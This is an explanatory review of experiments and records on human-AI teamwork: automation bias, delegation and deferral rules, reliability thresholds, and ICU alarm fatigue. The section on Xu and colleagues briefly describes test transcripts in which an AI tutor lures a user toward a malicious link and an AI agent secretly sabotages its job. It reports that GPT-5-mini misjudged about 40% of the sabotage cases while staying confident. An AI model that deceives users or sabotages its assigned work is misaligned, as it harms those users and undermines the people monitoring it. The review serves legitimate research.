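Skill helps if it lets the reviewer see the particular error. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that with correct suggestions, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made little difference when the AI was right but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced readers were misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions.

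Neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results in Schlicker's experiment, but it included only 11 experienced doctors, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Vinas's physicians made the same mistakes as lay people, but the disease was invented, so medical knowledge didn't help with the task, which required comparing rates.

Skilled reviewers can also reject good advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI that made natural errors rather than planted ones. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 4,327 readings the pathologist was right both with and without the AI, and in 477 the pathologist corrected a wrong diagnosis with its help. If the other 460 readings all ended in a wrong diagnosis,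 the pathologists must have been wrong in at least 340 readings in which the AI was right. Failing to use correct advice would then have caused far more errors than accepting wrong advice.

The planted-error trials could not have produced such a result because their machines were wrong too often. They erred in 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed the first ten, in half of the cases for Qazi's flawed group, and in half of Schlicker's recordings overall. These trials measure the effect of a wrong recommendation, not whether advice helps on balance. One also cannot simply multiply the harm they found by a more realistic error rate, because Rovira and colleagues found that errors in recommendations did more damage, relative to errors in information alone, when the machine was usually right. A pathologist who sees a wrong suggestion once in 44 readings may be less prepared for it than a physician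 who sees one in every second case.

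## Experiments on who hands which task to whom

When a person and a machine divide cases between them, whichever one assigns the cases can make two allocation errors. It can keep a case that only its partner would get right, or hand over a case that only it would get right. If both would be right, a handover may waste time but does not reduce accuracy.

Few experiments measure such errors. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that a 2024 review covered more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, of which only a small subset involved structured delegation.

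### Handing over in each direction

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who delegate to an AI with an AI that delegates to people. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019, later revised), describes the experiments in full. In the first experiment, 449 online workers labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels each time. The AI was an image-recognition network that gives each label a score, which can be read as the probability that the label is right.

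One group worked alone. A second group could press a button to hand any picture to the AI. These workers knew the AI's average accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for every correct label, whether they or the AI supplied it. A third group labelled all 100 pictures, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had delegated pictures to them. They counted the worker's answer when the AI's best score for a picture was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer otherwise.

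| Who labels the pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People choose what to hand to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI's score determines what goes to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

The workers who could delegate did only 2.3 points better than those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have done better by handing every task to the AI. When the AI's score determined who did which task, only three of the 146 worker-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

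These percentages also show how much each side could have gained. On average, only the AI was right on about 18 of the 100 pictures, and only the worker was right on about 13. A worker who delegated perfectly would therefore have got about 18 more pictures right, but the actual gain was about two. The AI-led division could have gained 13 over the AI working by itself, and it gained ten.

### Why people handed over the wrong pictures

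Workers might delegate badly because they dislike the AI, because they don't know a good rule, or because they can't tell which pictures are hard for them. Fügener and colleagues tested these explanations with another 453 workers, who rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every picture it was less than fully certain about, and the software applied that rule automatically for a third group.

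The advice raised the share of pictures handed over from 13% to 34%, so workers were willing to use the AI. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, and to 77.5% when the software applied the rule. Workers handed over nearly twice as many pictures as the 18 that only the AI could label in the first experiment, so they must often have chosen the wrong ones.

Their certainty was somewhat informative. In the group that delegated freely, workers were right on 43% of the pictures they kept with a certainty of 1, and on 87% of those they kept with a certainty of 4. But among the 41 pictures that fewer than 70% of unaided workers could label correctly, neither average certainty nor the handover rate depended reliably on how hard the picture was. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what they know. One plausible reason is that some pictures are hard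 because they look like something else, so a dog that resembles the wrong breed may feel as easy to label as one that really is easy.

In a follow-up, showing workers their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each picture changed neither accuracy nor the handover rate. This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't help, because accuracy in both groups was only about 54%, far below that in the earlier experiments, so many workers may not have been paying attention.

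Another follow-up used blurrier pictures, on which the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's to 48%. Dividing the pictures between people and the AI according to the AI's score still raised accuracy to about 63%. The AI therefore didn't have to be very accurate for this to work, as long as its scores were low on the pictures it was likely to get wrong.

### Misjudging the machine

To delegate well, people also need some knowledge of the machine. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people each decide 30 times whether to answer a question themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People delegated more if they thought the AI was accurate and less if they were confident in themselves. As they watched it succeed or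 fail, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

Participants also carried their estimates of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who rated the AI ten points higher than another participant at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since someone who uses one system for several tasks has some reason to expect its abilities to be correlated. In this experiment, though, a person impressed by the AI's answers about pictures would have handed it too much of the grammar checking. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing work with generative AI, predicts that such misjudgments will lead users to make both allocation errors, handing over work that needs human judgment and doing routine work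 themselves.

### Quiz teams that could mute their AI

Experienced people with a visible record of the machine's errors delegated much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one type of question, a moderator read clues that gradually became easier, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. After a wrong answer, the whole team was shut out of the question and could lose points. The AI answered on its own unless its team muted it, so leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. Muting lasted for the rest of the game.

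Teams muted an AI mainly because of its recent errors, and more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music. One AI interrupted a question about Christ to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs active. Together, these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have won.

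Teams made 9% of their muting decisions at the best moment, 73% too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average. The late decisions were less of a mistake than these figures suggest, because a team couldn't reverse its decision during the game, so it made sense to wait for more evidence. The best moment was also known only in hindsight.

The task was also probably easier than the one given to Fügener's workers. A team deciding whether to mute an AI needs to know how often the AI is wrong, which it can observe, while a worker deciding whether to hand over a single picture needs to know whether their own answer to that picture is wrong.

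A second type of question showed which signals teams trusted. The players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice, so they were choosing between answers rather than delegating. Gor and colleagues examined the cases in which teams revised their answer and at least one of the available answers was correct. In about 55% of these cases, the team adopted an answer on which both AIs agreed, and it was always right. This overstates how reliable agreement between the AIs is, because the analysis excluded questions that the players and both AIs all got wrong. In about a third of cases, the players relied on their own knowledge to choose, and they were right about 90% of the time. Choosing by the AIs' confidence scores was hardly better than tossing a coin, though teams did this in only about 11 cases.

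Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. Those 20 cases account for about half of all the correct AI answers that teams failed to adopt. Still, the teams' choice was reasonable, since two of their three sources agreed and they had no sure way of knowing that this was one of the exceptions where the majority was wrong.

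### Sending people the uncertain questions

Software can apply a deferral rule consistently, but the result depends on how people handle the cases it passes to them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with questions about science, long texts and obscure facts, and with transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They used GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, and about 420 online workers.

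On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division of the questions between them would have reached about 78%. The best rule based on confidence reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points above the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

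Xu and colleagues then looked at the questions on which the AI was least confident, the ones a deferral rule would send to people. New groups of workers answered these with help. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table gives the average accuracy of individual workers on the 122 questions reserved for testing.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
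|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Workers shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The confidence interval for the second gain runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so the gain could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

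This weakens the handover because a person can improve on the AI only on the 76 questions it gets wrong. On the other 46, a person can at best match the AI's answer. At the rates in the table, a worker without help corrects about 15 of the AI's errors and spoils 26 of its correct answers. With help, the worker corrects about 19 and spoils 18, for a net gain of one question. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from spoiling fewer correct answers, and the team could have avoided spoiling any by not handing over the 46 questions the AI gets right.

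Workers didn't distinguish well between good and bad suggestions. They adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried giving workers only parts of questions. The AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked workers for the rest and combined the results. This seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test set, because the AI divided up the wrong question. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link, but the AI splitting the question produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

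### How overconfidence keeps cases from people

A rule based on confidence sends a case to a person only if the machine reports low confidence, so an overconfident machine keeps cases it should hand over. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases, whether easy or hard. The machine is right in 95% of 700 easy cases and 60% of 300 hard ones, and it keeps every case in which it reports at least 80% confidence.

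| Confidence reported on easy and hard cases | Cases sent to the person | Right, of 1,000 | Right with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% (accurate) | 300 | 905 | 905 |
| 99% and 90% | 0 | 845 | 905 |
| 90% and 90% | 0 | 845 | 845 |

When the machine's confidence is accurate, it hands the 300 hard cases to the person and the team gets 905 cases right. If the machine instead reports 90% confidence on the hard cases, it keeps them all and the team gets 60 fewer right. Nobody notices the extra errors because no person sees those cases.

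If the machine's confidence is still higher on easy cases than on hard ones, the designer can fix the problem by raising the cutoff to 95%. If its confidence is 90% on every case, no cutoff can separate the hard cases from the easy ones, so the designer can only leave every case to the machine or send them all to the person, who would get 800 right.

Xu and colleagues found this second, worse problem in the deception transcripts. The AI's wrong answers were about as likely as its right ones to have the higher confidence score. In one set of transcripts, the task was to judge whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its assigned job. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these while its confidence stayed high. People could have helped, since workers and the AI disagreed on 60% of these yes-or-no questions, and one of them had to be right each time. But a rule based on confidence could not identify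 the cases the AI got wrong.

This probably explains part of the difference between the ten-point gain in Fügener's experiment and the 0.4-point gain in Xu's. Fügener's network had an average score of 0.769 on the 100 pictures and was right on 77, so its scores were accurate on average, and many of its errors had low scores. The people were also closer to the AI in ability, about five points behind it, compared with 19 in Xu's experiment.

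### How a handover changes the person's work

Fügener's calculation for the AI-led division used answers that people gave while labelling all 100 pictures. In practice, people would receive only the doubtful pictures, and a different mix of cases can change how they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first showed that deferral methods can produce a very uneven mix. On chest X-rays, three methods designed to refer about 10% of all cases to people sent them between 38% and 48% of the rarer class, because the training data contained few examples of it.

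They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when one in ten pictures was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were. They may have expected a more even mix and become suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the groups with uneven mixes, the longer a run of identical answers had been, the more often the answer that broke it was wrong.

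Pesenti and colleagues present this explanation as tentative. Other research, including work with airport screeners, has found the opposite pattern, in which people miss whatever is rare. Either way, a person's accuracy in ordinary work may not predict their accuracy on referred cases. Telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven would be an easy precaution, but the experiment didn't test it.

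None of these experiments varied how many cases a person received, although Kaza and colleagues' radar task had shown that accuracy can fall as the number rises. Pesenti and colleagues kept their task short to avoid fatigue, and accuracy stayed steady. A radiologist who receives only doubtful scans all day might tire sooner. Fügener and colleagues suggest instead that people would enjoy losing the routine cases, but they didn't measure this.

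Sessions of an hour or two also can't show whether people lose skills. If software handles the easy cases for years, trainees may see too few ordinary ones to learn what normal looks like. Most of the experiments concern single answers, whereas AI agents now take on long tasks. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer tasks leave users fewer chances to step in, so more depends on the first instructions and the final check.

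Blame is also missing from these experiments. Fügener's workers lost only a few cents if the AI mislabelled a picture they had handed over. A doctor could keep too many cases if they might have to answer for the machine's mistakes, or hand over too many if they expect the machine to be blamed.

When software assigns the work, people may have to answer for cases they didn't choose. *Task delegation from AI to humans*, which draws on a literature review and interviews, finds that this creates tensions that the usual remedies for delegation between people don't resolve. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) criticises current arrangements of this kind for ignoring human welfare and long-term social effects. For example, a referral rule that counts only correct answers would give the same person every case likely to end in a complaint.

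## What pooled studies show

The experiments on alarms, advice and delegation differ so much in their tasks, machines and participants that comparing them two at a time can't resolve their conflicting results. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that make it larger or smaller.

### Putting unlike results on one scale

Experiments may measure performance in different units, such as seconds or the share of correct answers. To average their results, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. The result is called Cohen's d. If an aid raises accuracy from 70% to 75% and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect is 0.5. An aid that cuts response times from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds also has an effect of 0.5 if the standard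 deviation is 0.4 seconds. Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d that corrects its tendency to exaggerate effects in small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

The common scale doesn't show practical importance, since an effect of 0.5 might mean a fifth of a second or one more correct diagnosis in twenty. On this scale, the effect also depends on how precisely an experiment measures each person. Suppose people are right about 80% of the time, their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an aid adds 5 points. If each person judges 500 images, the effect is about 0.94. If each judges only 15, chance spreads the scores much more widely, and the effect falls to about 0.44. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that used from 15 to 500 images, and they acknowledge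 that their method didn't account for this.

Other analyses record only whether a difference was statistically significant, or only how the conditions ranked. This lets them include experiments that didn't report standard deviations, but it discards the size of each effect. Significance also depends on the number of participants, so an analysis that records only significance can count a trivial difference in a large experiment as a benefit and miss an important difference in a small one.

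### The 70% estimate

A 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon is the source of the common rule that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. According to *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies of machines that detect or diagnose something. In every study, participants could see all the information the machine used and knew the machine could be wrong, and some participants worked without the machine.

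The studies gave 35 comparisons between working with and without an aid. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because the aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that itself differed from no aid. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

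Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes instead of significance scores. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because they lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. In the resulting 34 comparisons, more reliable aids again helped more, and the fitted line crossed zero benefit at 65% reliability. But the confidence interval for that crossing point ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effects.

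Only two of the 12 studies, the gauge experiment with 60% reliable aids and the simulated drone flight, found that an aid made anything worse. Both came from Dixon and Wickens's research group, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. The general trend is therefore much better supported than the 70% figure, which relies heavily on one group's experiments with people doing several demanding tasks at once.

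Rein and colleagues also checked whether more specific measures of the machine's errors predicted its benefit. Neither hit rate nor positive predictive value did. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of an aid's signals were true, yet it improved performance by more than one standard deviation. Higher false alarm rates seemed to go with smaller benefits, but removing four influential comparisons reversed the relationship. The type of error may still matter, because there were at most 30 comparisons, and differences between their very different tasks could easily hide an effect that shows up when a single experiment varies only the errors.

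The analysis also couldn't isolate the effect of a person's unaided skill, because most participants were novices and only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control. Rein and colleagues suspect that experienced controllers, who already do well alone, might do worse with an aid, even one that is right 80% or 90% of the time.

### Why a single cut-off misleads

Aids with similar reliability had very different effects in the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled. Positive numbers mean people did better with the aid.

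| Aid's reliability | Task | Effects (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Tracking and watching a gauge | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| 64% | Controlling a simulated drone | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| 67% | Air traffic control | 0.07 |
| 67% | Artificial visual search | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| 95% | Artificial detection task | 0.43 and 0.50 |
| 95% | Another artificial visual search | 5.78 and 6.46 |

A simple calculation shows why unaided skill should matter. If people follow an aid in a randomly chosen half of cases and use their own judgment in the rest, an aid that is right 70% of the time would raise one person's accuracy from 60% to 65% but lower another's from 95% to 82.5%. The break-even reliability for such people equals their own unaided accuracy. It is lower for anyone who can tell good advice from bad, or who uses the time saved on other work.

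Reliability also depends on what counts as a case. Rein and colleagues evaluated the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. In tests based on recorded traffic from the Washington area, its best score was 96.4% if every correct silence counted and 19.2% if none did. The software therefore passes or fails the 70% test depending on how many safely separated pairs of aircraft the analysts include. The pooled studies had the same problem, since some counted no correct silences and in others these made up as much as 95% of cases.

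When events are rare, a detector can have high reliability and still be nearly useless. The 95% reliable aid in the artificial detection task caught only 40% of events, and only 40% of its signals were true. These figures imply that a device that never signalled would have been slightly more reliable.

According to Wickens and Colcombe, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but below a reliability of about 75% they may go on using it even when they would do better without it. An ideal operator could ignore a bad aid, so this cut-off depends partly on people, and better training or displays might lower it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, still cite a threshold of 70–75%, although the benefits of the aids in their own experiment were clearest in difficult tasks.

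An aid well above the threshold doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people had an aid with a d′ of 3, which makes it right about 93% of the time when events and non-events are equally common. They underused it so much that their results approached those of the least efficient strategies in the comparison.

A single accuracy figure can also combine two different kinds of advice. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid that was right in 80% of trials overall, 70% of those with an alarm and 84% of those without. By the last quarter of the session, when the aid gave no alarm, 20 students almost always trusted it without checking and six almost never did. When it gave an alarm, these two groups were about equal in size. Students accepted 54% of alarms unchecked on average, but few individuals were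 close to that rate.

### Better routine work, worse failures

The 70% estimate concerns how often a machine is right. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch examined how much of the work a machine should take over. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation is higher when a machine handles later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or leaves the person less say at a given stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1.

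| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the machine failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also recommended or took actions. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, although the second figure appears to rest on only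 two experiments.

Rank correlations show the direction of the trade-off but not the quantities a designer needs to decide whether it is worth making. Suppose more automation prevents one error in every 100 routine cases but causes 30 extra errors in every 100 cases in which the machine fails. It would reduce total errors as long as the machine failed in less than about 3% of cases. If errors during failures were ten times as serious, the limit would be about 0.3%.

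Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, argue that the pattern may not apply outside simple laboratory tasks. They had licensed nuclear power plant crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Their workload didn't fall, and they didn't handle failures any worse. In a related paper, they say that twenty years of such studies have led them to prefer experiments in complex settings to models "of questionable predictive value".

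Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections (DOA stands for degree of automation). The automation in the simulator guided crews through test procedures and kept working when a valve in the plant failed, so it is not surprising that more automation didn't hurt. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. The experiment didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures. It had only eight crews in each order of conditions, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more "out of the loop" with more automation.

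The objection about the valve seems the strongest, because the model predicts what happens when the automation itself fails. But the objection only shows that the experiment didn't test this prediction, and it doesn't explain why workload didn't drop. Wickens and colleagues also concede that their side had little data from real operators in complex settings, and that the question remains open for such work.

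The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Most of the evidence in the 2014 analysis of failures comes from sudden, complete breakdowns. Slides from the Halden Project (2024), a nuclear safety research programme, also list automation that switches on or off inadvertently and a bad division of work between people and machines. A crew might notice a complete breakdown at once but take hours to notice a bad division of work, so a correlation found for one is weak evidence about the other.

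### How much wrong advice raises the risk of error

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on people's tendency to depend too much on automated advice, focusing on health care. It reports that most studies find better overall performance with decision support, but that the new errors it can introduce often go unrecognised. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), the review covered 74 studies, and its meta-analysis found that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

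The 26% increase is relative. If clinicians would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, or five extra errors per 100 such cases. If the system is wrong in one case in ten, its wrong advice would add about half an error per 100 cases overall. Correct advice in the other 90 cases would more than offset this, reducing total errors, if it prevented just one of the 18 errors clinicians would otherwise make there.

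Single experiments, such as the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, have found much larger effects, but that study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product was simulated. It also raises the concern that generative AI's fluent, confident language could lead people to accept wrong advice more often, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

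### Teams compared with their better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. They found 106 such experiments, with 370 comparisons, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone.

| Comparisons | Team compared with better partner (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
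|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Relative to the better partner working alone, teams did significantly better at creating content, such as text and images, than at choosing between options. But only 34 comparisons involved creating content, too few to establish that teams usually beat both partners at it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the partners can share this work because some parts need human insight and others are routine parts that an AI can do well. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance.

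The relative skill of the human and the machine made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

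Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. If people generally give their own judgment too much weight, this does little harm when they are better at the task than the AI and a lot when they aren't.

In the hotel review example, the team beat the person by 14 percentage points and lost to the AI by four. Across all 370 comparisons, teams did much better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. An article by MIT Sloan, where the research was done, emphasised the negative result and quoted the description "statistically significantly worse", but a headline saying that AI helps people make better decisions would have been equally true.

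If the law or safety rules require a person to make the decision, the alternative to the team is the person alone. If the AI could also work by itself, its own performance belongs in the comparison. The measured gain over people working alone may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such sign for the comparison with the better partner, but that comparison is slightly too strict. When two partners are about equally good, chance helps decide which one scores higher, so the score the team has to beat tends to overstate that partner's ability.

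Neither average describes a typical team well. In the comparisons with the better partner, almost 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments predate most current AI systems. If AI has since overtaken people at more of these tasks, more teams would now be in the group in which adding a person lowered performance.

People may still have had something to contribute despite these losses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how researchers statistically combined human and AI answers, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. This suggests that teams often lose useful information when a person has to decide whether to accept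 the AI's answer.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn when the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials. Only ten papers included conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case.

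| Comparisons | Without feedback (g, 95% interval) | With feedback (g, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations from the AI | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Negative numbers again mean that the team did worse than its better partner. When people got explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse, perhaps because people had no way to learn which explanations to believe. When people got both, the estimate was positive, but it came from only 24 comparisons and the interval includes zero.

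None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so another difference between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change. That makes some explanations less likely, but unrecorded characteristics or a combination of several characteristics could still explain the pattern.

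It is also unclear how far feedback could improve a team's performance. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual trials, when people had informative signals, they learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. Following the AI more often can bring a team up to its level, but to surpass it, people must recognise the cases it gets wrong. Even with feedback, the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's product inspection experiment did no better than their alarm alone.

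## Records from systems in everyday use

Hospitals, air traffic facilities and software companies have records of alarms and recommendations from ordinary work, sometimes millions of them. Unlike short experiments, these records can show how many alarms people face, how they respond after years with the same system, and what happens when events are rare. Sometimes a fault makes the machine treat similar cases differently, which creates a natural experiment.

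The main gap in such records is missed events. People usually respond to an alarm, but they rarely check cases in which the machine raised no alarm. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 cases, and 20 of those are real events. The detector caught 80% of all events if the other 9,900 cases contain five more, but only 10% if they contain 180. The alarm log is the same either way. A change that reduces alarms will also tend to look like an improvement in such a log, because the log doesn't record any additional misses.

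### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all bedside monitor data from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Monitors for the 461 patients treated that month produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two such beds would hear one about every four minutes.

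Four nurses with doctorates judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They compared all seven electrical traces of the heartbeat, only two of which appeared on the bedside screen, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. When two nurses judged the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time. Overall, the nurses found that 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Alarms checked | False |
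|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

The nurses checked only about 3% of the audible alarms, so the 88.8% figure doesn't describe hospital alarms in general. One patient, whose heartbeat produced weak signals in most of the traces, also accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

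Many of the true alarms were also of little use. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment even when the alarm is right, so none of its 4,361 alarms required action.

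The hospital's settings caused part of the problem. The manufacturer had set the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm to show a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible and had also lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 beats per minute to 130. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135 and set off 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and another 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. This patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit for this patient but didn't. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on.

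A short delay could prevent some alarms with little downside. If the monitors had waited ten seconds before sounding, 143 of the 168 true tachycardia alarms would have stayed silent, and all 12 that called for treatment would still have sounded, ten seconds later. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for other kinds of alarm, such as those for changes in the heart trace that can signal poor blood supply. A change must last at least a minute to count as a sign of this condition, and 91% of those alarms were for shorter changes.

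The nurses judged only alarms that had gone off, not dangerous rhythms that the monitors had missed, so the 88.8% figure does not show how many events a stricter threshold would miss. The alarm count shows that intensive care nurses work with far more false alarms than participants in the laboratory experiments did, but not how staff responded to alarms or whether false alarms led them to ignore true ones.

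### Predicting sepsis

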